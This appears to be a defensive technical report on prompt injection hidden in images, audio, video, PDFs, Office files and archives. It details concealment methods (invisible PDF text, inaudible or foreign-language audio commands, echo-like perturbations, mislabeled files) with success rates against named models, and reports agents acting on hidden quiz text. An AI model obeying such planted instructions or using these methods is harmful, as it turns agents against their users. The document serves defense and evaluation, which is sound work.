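All the hiding methods in the article involve text. Attackers shrank words to a single pixel, made them nearly transparent, marked them as hidden, or put them in the page's comments and metadata. Most of this text would be unreadable in a screenshot, so the attackers were probably targeting agents that read a page's text or code.

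The image attacks described so far, such as the calendar theft by Trail of Bits, were demonstrations by researchers. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues mention another that used faint text in screenshots processed by Comet, an AI browser. None of these is evidence that criminals have used the method.

However, the searches would probably have missed such attacks. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "If you are an LLM", and a picture of that phrase would not match. Google searched an archive that contains mainly the code and text of web pages. Google also left out social media, where strangers can easily put pictures in front of an agent.

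## How can audio carry instructions to an agent?

A text search for planted instructions would miss those in audio, just as it would miss those in images. Agents can receive audio from tools that fetch voicemail, meeting recordings, podcasts or video soundtracks, and outsiders often control part of that audio. Anyone who knows a phone number can leave a voicemail, anyone in a meeting can add to the recording, and advertisers supply part of many podcasts.

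There is much less evidence about audio returned by tools than about images. Researchers have tested models with recordings that accompanied a user's question and with sounds played near a microphone. The AgentDojo tests put malicious images in tool results while an agent was working on a task, but none of the main audio studies did the same with a malicious clip. The success rates in those studies show what audio models can be made to do, but they are weaker evidence of how often an agent would follow instructions in a voicemail.

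### Transcribed speech and direct audio

In one common design, a speech recognizer turns the recording into text, and the language model reads the transcript. The host can run a text filter on the transcript before the model reads it. If a caller says "Please send me last month's invoices", the filter gets the same words it would get if the request came by email.

In the other design, the model takes in the sound directly, as vectors or as tokens from a vocabulary of sounds. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says developers adopted this design because a chain of separate programs is slow and loses information such as tone of voice. The paper on *OmniVinci* (2025), a model that accepts sound and images, compares the two designs on spoken requests. When there was noise or an accent, the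 model followed requests better if it received the audio directly. Skipping the speech recognizer also saved time and memory.

A host that passes audio directly to the model can still transcribe a copy of the clip for scanning, but the speech recognizer and the model may interpret the clip differently.

Many models now accept audio directly. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested 30 configurations of such models, including versions of Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni. Of the 30, 16 were proprietary.

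Audio files can also contain written labels, such as a title and an artist's name. Schneider points out that an attacker can put an instruction in these labels, and an agent that reads them will receive the instruction without processing any sound.

### Early attacks on speech recognition

Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes targeted attacks on speech-to-text systems, in which a slightly altered recording produces the transcript the attacker wants. If an agent reads transcripts, the attacker's sentence would appear in the text, where a text filter might catch it.

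Other attacks make the transcript less useful for scanning. Schneider describes a 2024 attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, in which a 0.64-second sound at the start of a recording made Whisper produce no text more than 97% of the time. If a host ran its filter on Whisper's transcript but gave the model the original audio, the filter would receive an empty string while the model received the whole message.

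In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked language models with altered sounds. According to Chen and colleagues, the sounds made a model include the attacker's instruction in its own reply, which stayed in the conversation and influenced what the model did next. The attacks were proofs of concept, and people could hear the alterations.

### Plainly spoken instructions

The simplest method is to record someone speaking the instruction or generate it with a speech synthesizer. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made test recordings by converting instructions to speech and inserting each one at the beginning, middle or end of an ordinary audio track. The original sound remained complete, so a model could still answer the user's question about it.

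Anyone who played the recording would hear the instruction, but people often ask an agent to summarize a meeting so that they don't have to listen to it.

Plain speech may not be the attacker's best option. Zhang and colleagues tried synthetic speech as a defense and found that two audio models obeyed spoken instructions less often than written ones. Some models aren't designed to take spoken instructions. Chen and colleagues list Qwen-Audio and Gemma-3n as models that only analyze recordings.

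### Speech masked by other sound

An attacker can also disguise a spoken command or play it while someone else is talking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a nearby attacker plays a second voice while a person is speaking to a voice assistant. The attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters or the developer's instructions.

The researchers wrote 200 pairs of commands, one from the user and one from the attacker, and disguised the attacker's command in ten ways. They gave the mixed recordings to 11 models with simulated tools. Another language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker by comparing the agent's replies and tool calls with its behavior without the attack.

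The table gives the average success rate across the 11 models.

| Disguise | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Signals above the range of human hearing (two methods) | 82% and 71% |
| Short pulses | 76% |
| Foreign language | 72% |
| Regional dialect | 56% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% |
| Altered speed | 42% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% |
| Whisper | 6% |

Across all ten disguises, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's commands 69.1% of the time, GPT-4o's audio version 49.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 27.0%. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. It probably failed to understand many of the attacker's commands too, so its low rate is not good evidence of resistance.

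These figures may not carry over to tool results. In the experiment, the user and the attacker spoke in the same recording, so the model had to choose which voice to follow. When a tool returns a voicemail, the user's request has usually arrived separately, and the host labels the clip as coming from a tool. That might make the model less likely to follow instructions in the clip, but the study didn't test this.

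The two most covert methods also depend on hardware, because they use signals that people can't hear but that a microphone's imperfections can turn into ordinary speech frequencies. A file sent straight from a server to a model doesn't pass through a microphone.

The foreign-language method is easier to apply to recordings. A user who played the clip might hear a background voice and not understand it, but the model can process dozens of languages and would be able to interpret it. If the host transcribed the clip, its text filter would also have to work in that language.

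Liu and colleagues also tested what people notice, using a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant and 20 volunteers from their own laboratory. The volunteers seldom noticed the inaudible commands, which still succeeded about 60% of the time. They often noticed the pulses. With dialects and similar disguises, they tended to hear a voice without understanding the command. In a separate demonstration, a barely perceptible command made the phone share the user's location and text the link to the attacker.

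### Adversarial perturbations that sound like an echo

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate small changes to a recording, much as they can to the pixels of an image. Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models this way. Their altered clips steered each model into writing the attacker's instruction, or the tool call itself, as its own reply, so the method also worked on models that don't take spoken instructions.

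The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the recording, so the researchers optimized each clip against many possible requests and then tested it on 100 others. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, these clips worked more than 77% of the time for every attacker goal. Clips optimized for a single request worked with new ones 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the goal.

Most of the tests only required the model to say something, such as claiming that the recording was empty, refusing to help, stating a falsehood, giving the user a phishing link or adopting a different personality. Average success rates for these goals ranged from 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was an exception, at 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 sound tokens, which gave the attack fewer ways to influence it.

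Three of the models could also call tools, and the researchers gave them simple ones for searching the web, downloading files, listing calendar events and sending email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with the right details. Where the table gives a range, the researchers tried two forms of the target reply.

| Unauthorized action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
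|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a chosen phrase | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a chosen file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| List calendar events, then email them to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini did better on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The team then sent clips to commercial versions of these models. Tool attacks succeeded 58% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% of the time against Voxtral-Mini. They succeeded 41% of the time against the larger Voxtral-Small, even though the team had prepared those clips on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

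These rates overstate how often a new clip would work, because the researchers sent only attacks that had already succeeded on their own computers. They also had open versions of two of the three models and a close relative of the third. Attackers lack that advantage against GPT, Gemini and Claude models, whose parameters are secret. The researchers acknowledge that their clips transfer poorly between model families.

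The paper describes the changes as imperceptible but reports no listening test. The researchers shaped the changes to resemble a room's echo and estimated the distortion with software. For speech, the altered clip's signal was about 850 times as strong as the distortion (29.3 decibels). That figure leaves out the echo itself, because they measured the distortion against a copy of the original with an echo already added. Few people would question an echo in a meeting recording, but it could stand out in a studio podcast.

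The attack worked less often on longer recordings. Altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89%. The researchers ran this test only on Gemma-3n, and they were trying to make the model claim that it couldn't hear anything, so the results don't show how well a tool attack would work in an hour-long meeting.

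### Forbidden answers and unauthorized actions

Some of the highest success rates for audio attacks come from jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who controls the whole input and wants an answer that the model's safety training forbids. Schneider reports that an attack called AudioJailbreak succeeded about 87% to 88% of the time in tests with ten models, even when the sound came from a speaker across the room.

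In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only the recording and wants the model to abandon the user's request. The action the attacker requests may look harmless, because agents routinely search the web and send email. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still email the user's calendar to a stranger, so a jailbreak rate shows little about how often an agent would call a tool for an attacker.

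*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes a scenario in which an attacker plays noise near someone else's voice assistant to make it wake up and, for example, send money. But the experiment measured the text that the model Qwen2-Audio produced, so it didn't show that an assistant would complete the payment.

### Compression, resampling and playback through a speaker

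Plainly spoken instructions survive almost any processing that leaves speech understandable. Converting a voicemail to MP3 or reducing its sampling rate may dull the voice, but a person and a model can usually still understand the words.

Very high frequencies are easier to remove. A digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a file with 16,000 samples per second holds nothing above 8,000 hertz. People can hear up to about 20,000 hertz, so such a file cannot contain a command pitched too high to hear. If a microphone has already converted the command to ordinary speech frequencies, the command remains in the file, but someone who plays the recording might hear it.

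Audio perturbations vary in how well they survive processing. MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, and an attacker might hide changes in that same detail. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple filters easily remove changes hidden this way. Their own echo-like changes may be harder to remove. They tried to detect altered clips by resampling or filtering them and comparing the model's responses before and after, but did only slightly better than chance. They think the processing left most of the changes intact, but they didn't measure how often the processed clips still worked.

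Playing a clip through a speaker adds background noise and echo and weakens some frequencies, but an attacker can allow for this in advance. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* tested this by playing attack noise through a laptop speaker, recording it and giving the recording to the model. The attack worked 70% of the time, and more often when the researchers had included random noise in the optimization.

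The speaker's position matters too. In tests by Liu and colleagues at half a meter, the average success rate fell from 69% with the speaker directly in front of the phone to 28% with it 90 degrees to the side. They also tried foreign-language commands on three models at distances of 2 to 5 meters. Ten of the 12 combinations worked, but these were individual cases, not measured rates.

An attack hidden in audio that reaches an agent through a tool result has to survive being played aloud and recorded mainly when the attacker is in the room where someone else is recording. An attacker who uploads a podcast supplies the file directly, so the attack only has to survive the conversions that the hosting site, the agent's host and the model's provider apply.

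### Video as frames and sound

The Model Context Protocol has no content block for video, so a server has to send video as a link or an embedded resource. Before a model can use the video, a program usually has to extract still frames and perhaps the soundtrack. An attacker can therefore place instructions in the frames or the soundtrack, or split them between the two.

Lu and colleagues made test videos by inserting three seconds of written instructions at the beginning, middle or end of ordinary ones. In March 2026 Schneider found few published studies of attacks through video and no public incidents.

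A scanner can also miss an instruction in a video if it checks fewer frames than the model receives. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames, and processing all of them would take a lot of computation, so software often selects frames at regular intervals. If the model receives one frame per second, a three-second instruction will appear in about three of those frames. A scanner that checks one frame every ten seconds has a 30% chance of catching the instruction, assuming it is equally likely to appear at any moment.

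Sampling can also protect the agent by accident, because an instruction that appears between the sampled frames never reaches the model. But if the scanner and the model receive different frames, the model may receive an instruction that the scanner missed. A host can avoid this by extracting the frames once, scanning them and sending the same ones to the model. If the model's provider extracts the frames instead, the host may not know which ones to scan.

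## What instructions can documents and other binary files carry?

A PDF can't influence an agent until a program decodes it. The model receives only what that program produces, which might be text, images of the pages or nothing. The same PDF can therefore be harmless with one host and carry an instruction into the model with another. A file can also pass a check before it is decoded, and its contents can reach the model many steps later.

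### Three ways to open a file

A document usually reaches the model in one of these ways:

- **Text extraction.** The host or the model's provider copies the words out of the file, and the model receives them as text. A text filter can check them if it runs after the extraction.
- **Page rendering.** A program draws each page as it would appear on a screen, and the model receives the pictures. An attacker can then use any of the methods that work for images.
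- **Delayed opening.** The host saves the file, and the agent later opens it with another tool, such as a command line. The contents arrive in a new tool result, after the host has checked the first one.

Text extraction is the most common method for Office documents, largely because of cost. It costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the pages and having a model read them, according to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026). Some providers combine methods. Anthropic extracts the text of each PDF page and gives it to Claude with an image of the page.

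The choice can also affect whether the model obeys, since most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested followed instructions less often when given them as images than as text.

### One PDF, two different instructions

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. Some place characters at certain positions, and others place pictures or lines. A renderer carries out the commands to paint the page. A text extractor finds the commands that place characters and works out which letters those characters stand for.

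Suppose the delivery notice for order 4417 is one page with three items. The first is an ordinary line of text with the delivery date. The second is an instruction for AI assistants to email the customer's order history to a stranger, written in text that is marked as invisible in the file. The third is a scanned slip, stored as an image, with a printed request to change the delivery address.

| Item in the PDF | Text extraction | Page rendering |
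|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Included | Included |
| Unpainted line about the order history | Included by many extractors | Missing |
| Scanned slip about the address | Missing | Included |

Text extraction gives the model the request for the order history, which the customer can't see on the page, while rendering gives it the request to change the address, which a text filter can't read. If the provider supplies both versions, as Anthropic does, the model gets both requests, and a scan of only one version would miss one of them.

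A host can't simply reject every PDF that contains invisible text. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognized words to a scanned page so that people can search and copy the text.

The visible page and the extracted text can also differ on the same word. PDF allows a file to declare replacement text for part of a page, a feature intended for accessibility and copying. In an example from *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026), the page shows "SAFE" but some extractors return "FRAUD". A filter that searches for hidden text finds nothing to remove, because all the text on the page is visible.

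### How PDF software and AI services differ

Liu and Ming identified 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. Some hide text, some replace it, some change the order of the words, and others depend on how a program handles incomplete font information. They tested 16 PDF programs and libraries, and each technique worked on at least one. Among the programs that both display PDFs and extract their text, 9 techniques worked on Adobe Acrobat and 22 on PDFium, the open-source software behind Chrome's PDF viewer.

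The researchers then submitted PDFs to seven commercial AI services and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the techniques made the model repeat a claim or answer that was not on the visible page. A technique counted if it worked even once in ten attempts, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of technique, service and task worked at least eight times. The false content never appeared in 1,260 control runs without the manipulation.

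These figures depend more on the PDF software than on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability, but the same 15 techniques worked on all three. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 techniques through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's.

A service can also switch methods without telling the user. None of the 25 techniques worked in Gemini's web chat when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that the service was rendering the pages as images. When Liu and Ming padded the documents to 120 pages and left the manipulated page at the end, 21 techniques worked. Processing long documents as images is expensive, so Google may have set the service to switch to text extraction above a certain length. A developer who tested Gemini with only a one-page PDF would have concluded that hidden text was no threat.

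The planted content was all false claims and wrong answers. The study shows that hidden text reaches models and that they usually treat it as true, but it doesn't measure how often they would follow an instruction delivered the same way.

### Hidden text in Office files

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, most of them in XML, a text format. A Word document's main text is in one of these files, and its footers and comments are in others. Programs that extract the text differ in which files they read and whether they leave out text that Office would hide.

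Li put unique marker words in different parts of test documents and ran ten popular extractors on them. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person would see in the normal view. In 19 of these, the extractor returned hidden text, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text.

PowerPoint extractors erred mostly by returning text that an audience wouldn't see. One of them, Microsoft's markitdown, returned nine kinds of it, including speaker notes, hidden slides and the descriptions attached to pictures. Several spreadsheet extractors returned hidden rows and sheets. Word extractors erred mostly by omitting visible text, and two of them left out six kinds, such as headers, footnotes and text boxes.

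Text missing from the scanner's extraction can be as dangerous as extra text if the agent uses a different extractor. If the scanner's extractor drops footers and the agent's keeps them, an instruction in a footer reaches the agent unscanned, even though anyone who opens the document can read it.

Hidden content is too common to treat as a sign of an attack. In Li's sample of real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 7% of Word documents had hidden text, and 5% of spreadsheets had cell comments. A host that rebuilt files without these parts would delete a lot of legitimate material.

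In October 2026, Li also tested eight chat assistants and coding agents with five kinds of misleading document, none of which contained an instruction. The products gave the false reading in 64% of 400 trials. In one document, Excel displayed a total of $1,000, but the file stored the number as 1,000,000. Seven of the eight products reported the larger figure in at least nine of ten trials.

The test closest to prompt injection used a report that falsely claimed a security certification in text that Word doesn't display. Five of the eight products repeated the claim in all ten trials. An instruction in the same place would presumably have reached those models, though they might not have followed it.

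Text extraction skips pictures inside documents, such as a screenshot pasted into a Word file, but page rendering shows them to the model. Some scanners, including Google Cloud's in Gemini Enterprise, also skip these pictures.

### Hidden instructions in PDFs

People have already used hidden text to influence AI systems. *Prompt Injection 2.0* describes researchers who hid prompts in academic papers to get favorable reviews from AI reviewers, and Li mentions job applicants who hide text in résumés to influence automated screening. *IntraGuard* (2026) uses hidden instructions in manuscripts against reviewers who hand their reviewing to a chatbot. It reports that simple versions can fail in long manuscripts, where the planted text can get lost during extraction or receive little weight from the model.

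In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether a detector can find such instructions. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden text designed to extract the developer's instructions, steal data, misuse tools or change a summary. When they gave Meta's Prompt Guard the extracted text of 2,919 test files, it caught about 245 of the 973 attacks (25%). The other scores they report imply that it flagged about 2% of the harmless files.

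The poor result may be partly because extraction discards the most suspicious fact about the text, that it was invisible to readers. "Recommend this supplier" is unremarkable in a business report unless it is off the edge of the page. Some of the hidden messages were also broken into fragments or spelled out by the first letters of lines, which would make them hard for a text classifier to recognize.

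The researchers' own detector also used the file's structure, such as the position and size of text. It caught 971 of the 973 attacks and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. The test files were synthetic and came from the same generator as the training data. When the researchers withheld attacks that spell out messages with first letters from training, the detector scored the malicious file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They did not test whether any model would obey the instructions.

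### Howard's algebra quiz

James Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (November 2026) describes a test of what Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would do with hidden text. Howard gave them two versions of an algebra quiz, both with the same five visible problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had text that was in the PDF but not on the visible page, including a sixth problem, *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0.

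Howard asked for a complete answer sheet and didn't mention hidden text. Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly in the second version, and neither added a sixth problem in the first. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, and then solved the problem anyway.

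The hidden text also contained more obvious attempts at manipulation. These were requests for the solver to identify its provider and version, make a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. The answer sheets showed no sign that either assistant had complied with these requests, which looked out of place in a quiz, although the assistants did accept another that looked like part of the work.

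This demonstration is small, since Howard ran each assistant only once on each version and didn't control how it processed the PDF. Solving an extra problem is also a reasonable response to a request for a complete answer sheet, and both assistants disclosed what they had done. But an agent told to pay every invoice in a document could lose money by behaving the same way, and if it runs unattended, nobody may read its note that one invoice was invisible.

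### Attachments, image metadata and archives

A PDF or an Office file can contain other complete files, such as a spreadsheet attached to a PDF report. Ordinary text extraction usually doesn't open attachments, and page rendering shows at most an icon. The contents reach the model only if a program extracts and decodes the attachment, so a scan of the report's pages doesn't cover them.

Comments in a PDF are less predictable. Depending on the settings, a renderer may draw the full comment, an icon or nothing, and an extractor may include its text or leave it out.

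Photographs often contain EXIF metadata, which can include details such as the camera model, editing software, time and location (*Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2025). An image encoder works on pixels, so it doesn't pass these fields to the model. An instruction in them becomes a risk when a host or tool reads the metadata and returns it as text, as it might with the title of an audio file. An agent that sorts holiday photos by date could well use such a tool.

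SVG images work differently because an SVG file is text. It describes shapes and can include a title and a description, which may not appear in the picture. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems that retrieve documents, extracts both fields and makes them available to the model. If a host renders the SVG as pixels instead, the model receives only what is visible.

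Reading an archive such as a ZIP file takes at least two steps, unpacking it and then decoding each file inside according to its format. A text filter can't find a sentence in the compressed bytes, even if the archive contains only a plain text file, but an agent with a command line can unpack the archive in a second.

An agent may read an attacker's text before it opens any file in an archive. Listing the archive's contents returns file names chosen by the sender, and *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found that directory listings can carry instructions into the model. If the archive is encrypted, the host can't inspect its contents without the password and has to decide whether to block the archive or let it through uninspected.

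### Files with the wrong label

Programs can identify a file by trusting the media type the sender declared, checking the file name extension, or examining the first bytes. The base64 string for the delivery notice begins with "JVBERi0x", which decodes to "%PDF-1", the usual start of a PDF.

The danger arises when the scanner and the decoder identify a file's type in different ways. If a server labels a PDF as a PNG image, a scanner that relies on the label will send it to an image detector, which can't decode it. If the scanner lets through files it can't check and the host saves the PDF, the agent may open it with a program that identifies PDFs by their first bytes. The text then reaches the model unscanned, although both programs worked as designed.

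Checking the first bytes solves only part of this problem. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are normally ZIP archives, so they start with the same bytes as any other ZIP file. To tell them apart, a program has to read the list of parts inside. It is safest for the host to identify the file once and make both the scanner and the decoder use that result.

### Files that an agent opens after the check

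Delayed opening separates the scan from the moment when the content reaches the model. With the delivery notice, the sequence might be:

1. The supplier's server returns the PDF in an embedded resource.
2. The host's text filter checks the sentence that came with it and finds nothing wrong.
3. The host saves the PDF in a folder the agent can use.
4. Twenty steps later, the agent runs a command that extracts the PDF's text.
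5. The command returns the hidden instruction as ordinary text.

A text filter could read the instruction at step 5, but only if the host also checks the results of its own local tools. A gateway between the host and the supplier's server could not, because the file is already on the agent's machine. The new result comes from the command line, not the supplier, so the instruction may seem to have a trusted source unless the host has recorded where the file came from.

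Scanning the file's text before saving it helps, but the agent may later read a different version. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system for office work that keeps extracted copies of documents beside the originals. The agent's search tools use the copies, while its Python and shell commands open the originals. A copy can also be out of date if the original has changed since extraction.

Coding agents often choose a decoder themselves, and the choice can vary between runs. Li found that GitHub's Copilot CLI converted documents with a standard program, while Claude Code and Google's Antigravity tended to unpack the files and inspect their parts. These two agents were misled in 24% and 22% of trials, compared with 86% for Copilot CLI. But an agent that inspects every part of a file may also find instructions that a simpler extractor would have left out. Li's documents contained no instructions,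 so the results don't show whether thorough inspection makes injection more or less likely to succeed.

### Why antivirus software looks for something else

Ordinary malware in a document attacks the computer. A damaged font in a PDF might exploit a programming error in the viewer and make it run the attacker's code. A Word file might contain a harmful macro, a small program that runs inside Office. These attacks don't need a language model, and fixing the error or disabling macros can stop them.

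A planted instruction can work without such an error. Li's misleading files were valid and used only standard features, and the extractors that opened them did not crash or run hidden code. The harm occurs when a model later acts on the extracted text.

Antivirus programs compare files with known malicious code, check for suspicious structures, and sometimes open a file in isolation and record what it does. A sentence in a PDF asking an assistant to forward some invoices contains no code and does nothing when a viewer opens the file. The same sentence could be a legitimate request from a manager or an example in a training manual. Whether it is dangerous depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and which tools the agent has, and an antivirus program doesn't normally have access to that information.

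A host that opens untrusted files needs protection against malicious code as well as hidden instructions, since its extractor can have exploitable errors like any other program. Hidden instructions can also lead to malware. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes an attack called ZombAIs, in which hidden instructions on a web page led a browsing agent to download malware. Antivirus software might have caught the downloaded program, but only after the agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

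## How well does converting content to text and scanning it work?

A host can convert the words in a picture, recording or document to text and run an ordinary text filter on them. This reuses software many developers already have, and it can catch instructions that are plainly written or clearly spoken. In one test on screenshots, the best of five text filters caught 29% of attacks after OCR. A scanner built for screenshots caught 66%, but it also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots.

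### From file to verdict

To scan the delivery result for order 4417, the host would go through these steps for each content block:

1. The host determines the real file type from the contents, not the label, and uses that answer in every later step.
2. It decodes the base64 and unpacks the file. If the block is an image, it also shrinks it to the size the agent's model will receive.
3. An extractor produces text. OCR does this for images, a speech recognizer for audio, and a parser for documents.
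4. The host passes the text to the filter with a note of its origin, such as "supplier's server, block 2, PNG, OCR".
5. The host blocks the content, flags it or releases it.

A PDF needs both a parser and OCR because, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out, each can miss text that the other finds.

The note of origin matters because the same sentence can be harmless from one source and suspicious from another. "Please send the March invoices" is an ordinary request from the user but would be odd on a supplier's tracking page. A classifier such as Prompt Guard accepts only a string, so the host has to apply the note through its own rules. A language model used as the filter can take the note as part of its input.

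If the host blocks an image, it should tell the agent that it withheld something, or the agent may conclude that the tool returned nothing. If it flags the image, it can ask the user before the agent's next sensitive action. If it releases the image or a recording, it should send the original rather than the transcript, because models tend to obey the transcript more readily. OCR errors offer little protection. When Liu and colleagues corrected the errors in the planted commands, the share of commands the model carried out rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

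OCR returns an empty string for a photograph with no writing in it, but also for a page it failed to read. A text filter will pass both, so empty transcripts need to be handled separately.

### Attacks with no words to extract

Converting content to text and scanning it works best on large, high-contrast type, clear speech and ordinary document text. It can still miss readable words if a component stops reading early, as Amazon's image filter does after 100 words.

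Adversarial perturbations and picture puzzles contain no words to extract, so better OCR would not help with either. NVIDIA considers OCR and keyword filters ineffective against the puzzles.

Faint words are an intermediate case. An attacker who makes the words too faint for OCR risks making them too faint for the model as well, and Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that defenders could exploit this trade-off. But the attack can still succeed if the model can read slightly fainter text than the OCR software can.

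### Detection rates for OCR and a text filter

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested text extraction and scanning together on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots of web pages. They extracted the text with DeepSeek-OCR and gave it to five detectors. For each detector, the table shows the share of attacks caught, averaged over eight kinds of attack, the share of harmless screenshots flagged, and the time taken after text extraction.

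| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless screenshots flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, which asks a language model for a verdict | 29% | 0% | 1.31 s |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 7% | 0% | 0.01 s |
| Known-answer detection, which checks whether the text distracts a model from a set task | 2% | 3% | 0.48 s |
| DataSentinel, a trained version of known-answer detection | 2% | 2% | 0.66 s |
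| A classifier trained on text vectors | 0% | 0% | under 0.01 s |

Three of the eight kinds of attack used perturbations, which contain no words for OCR to find. Without those three, PromptArmor's average rises to 46%. It caught more than three quarters of the attacks that stated a harmful task openly in pop-ups, emails or messages, but none in another set of pop-ups.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that supplied most of these images, gave PromptArmor the attackers' text directly, which helps to separate the OCR's failures from the filter's. PromptArmor caught 92% of the explicit instructions planted in web forms, compared with 39% after OCR. For planted forum posts and issue reports, the rates were 61% and 38%. OCR errors may explain part of the drop, especially for the forms, because that attack uses nearly transparent text. But the instruction may also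 have been harder to pick out after OCR, because the detector received a whole page of text instead of an isolated passage.

PromptArmor caught only 1% of one set of pop-ups even when it had their exact text, because the surrounding words obscured the instruction. Better OCR would have made almost no difference, which points to a weakness in the filter itself.

Du and colleagues also built a scanner, SnapGuard. It extracts text with Tesseract, a much faster OCR program, and searches the text for requests to click, follow a link, enter credentials or override a task. It runs Tesseract on both the original image and a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can bring out pale text. The text search alone caught 49% of the attacks and flagged 5% of harmless images on average. The full scanner, which also checks the image's texture, caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless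 embedded pictures and 14% of harmless screenshots.

Replacing the search patterns with Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose language model, reduced detection to 37% and doubled false alarms to 18%, so a more flexible filter is not always better. However, an attacker who learns the fixed patterns can avoid them by using different words.

Wording can strongly affect detection. In a *WAInjectBench* test, researchers rewrote the forum attacks by hand to remove the explicit instructions but keep the intent. PromptArmor caught 70% of the originals and 36% of the rewritten versions. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten attacks still worked on agents, so some may have been weaker as well as harder to detect.

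A separate scan can still be useful when the agent's own model is good at recognizing attacks. *BrowseSafe++* compared how 15 models classified a page with how they behaved when working on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the classification test.

### When the extractor and the agent's model read different things

The method's central weakness is that the filter scans the extracted text, while the agent acts on what its own model reads in the original. Davison reports DeepKeep's claim that OCR scanners missed text in images that the models could still read.

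A multimodal model can extract the text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested whether several models could find and copy instructions overlaid on images, and most detected more than 80% of them. Using the agent's own model as the extractor should further reduce the mismatch between the extracted text and what the agent reads, although a different prompt can still change what the model extracts.

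But a multimodal extractor can obey the instruction it is supposed to copy. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out a planted command to replace the answer. When the document was text, the model obeyed the command in 89 of 90 trials. It did better with page images, copying 67% to 76% of the commands, depending on the type. GPT-5-nano copied only 37% to 54% of the commands in images, but it also obeyed almost none of them. An agent running on GPT-5-nano would therefore have been fairly safe, but it would be dangerous to use GPT-5-nano as the extractor for an agent whose model does obey them.

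Multimodal models can also write down words that aren't there. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five of them with traditional OCR on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When characters on the page were altered, every multimodal model strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did. A model may write a likely word in place of the one on the page. These scripts are a hard test, and such errors may be rarer in English screenshots, but scanning requires a transcript that matches the page.

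People can sometimes read text that a model can't. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) describes images from real moderation traffic with web domains, contact details and slogans built into their coarse structure. People could read the text by squinting, but the reviewing model reported none. Shrinking the images before review recovered only part of the text. Such an image can't instruct an agent whose model also misses the text, but it could affect an agent trained to read this kind of writing.

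The host can narrow these gaps by scanning several versions of the content, such as the original image, the reduced one and an inverted copy. Without the inverted copy, SnapGuard's detection rate fell from 66% to 57%. *BrowseSafe++* found a similar benefit from converting web pages into three text formats. The open model GPT-OSS caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when an alarm in any of the three was enough. However, each extra version adds time and can cause more false alarms.

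### Transcribing recordings

The transcript of a ten-minute voicemail contains about 1,500 words at an ordinary speaking rate, which would fill roughly four of Prompt Guard's windows.

The available measurements concern harmful content and jailbreaks, not instructions planted in a tool result. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) combined a text filter for transcripts with a separate detector for sounds and voices. They report higher accuracy than Gemini 3 as the judge, with nearly half the delay. They added the sound detector because a transcript leaves out things such as a scream or a speaker's age, but for prompt injection the words usually matter more than the voice.

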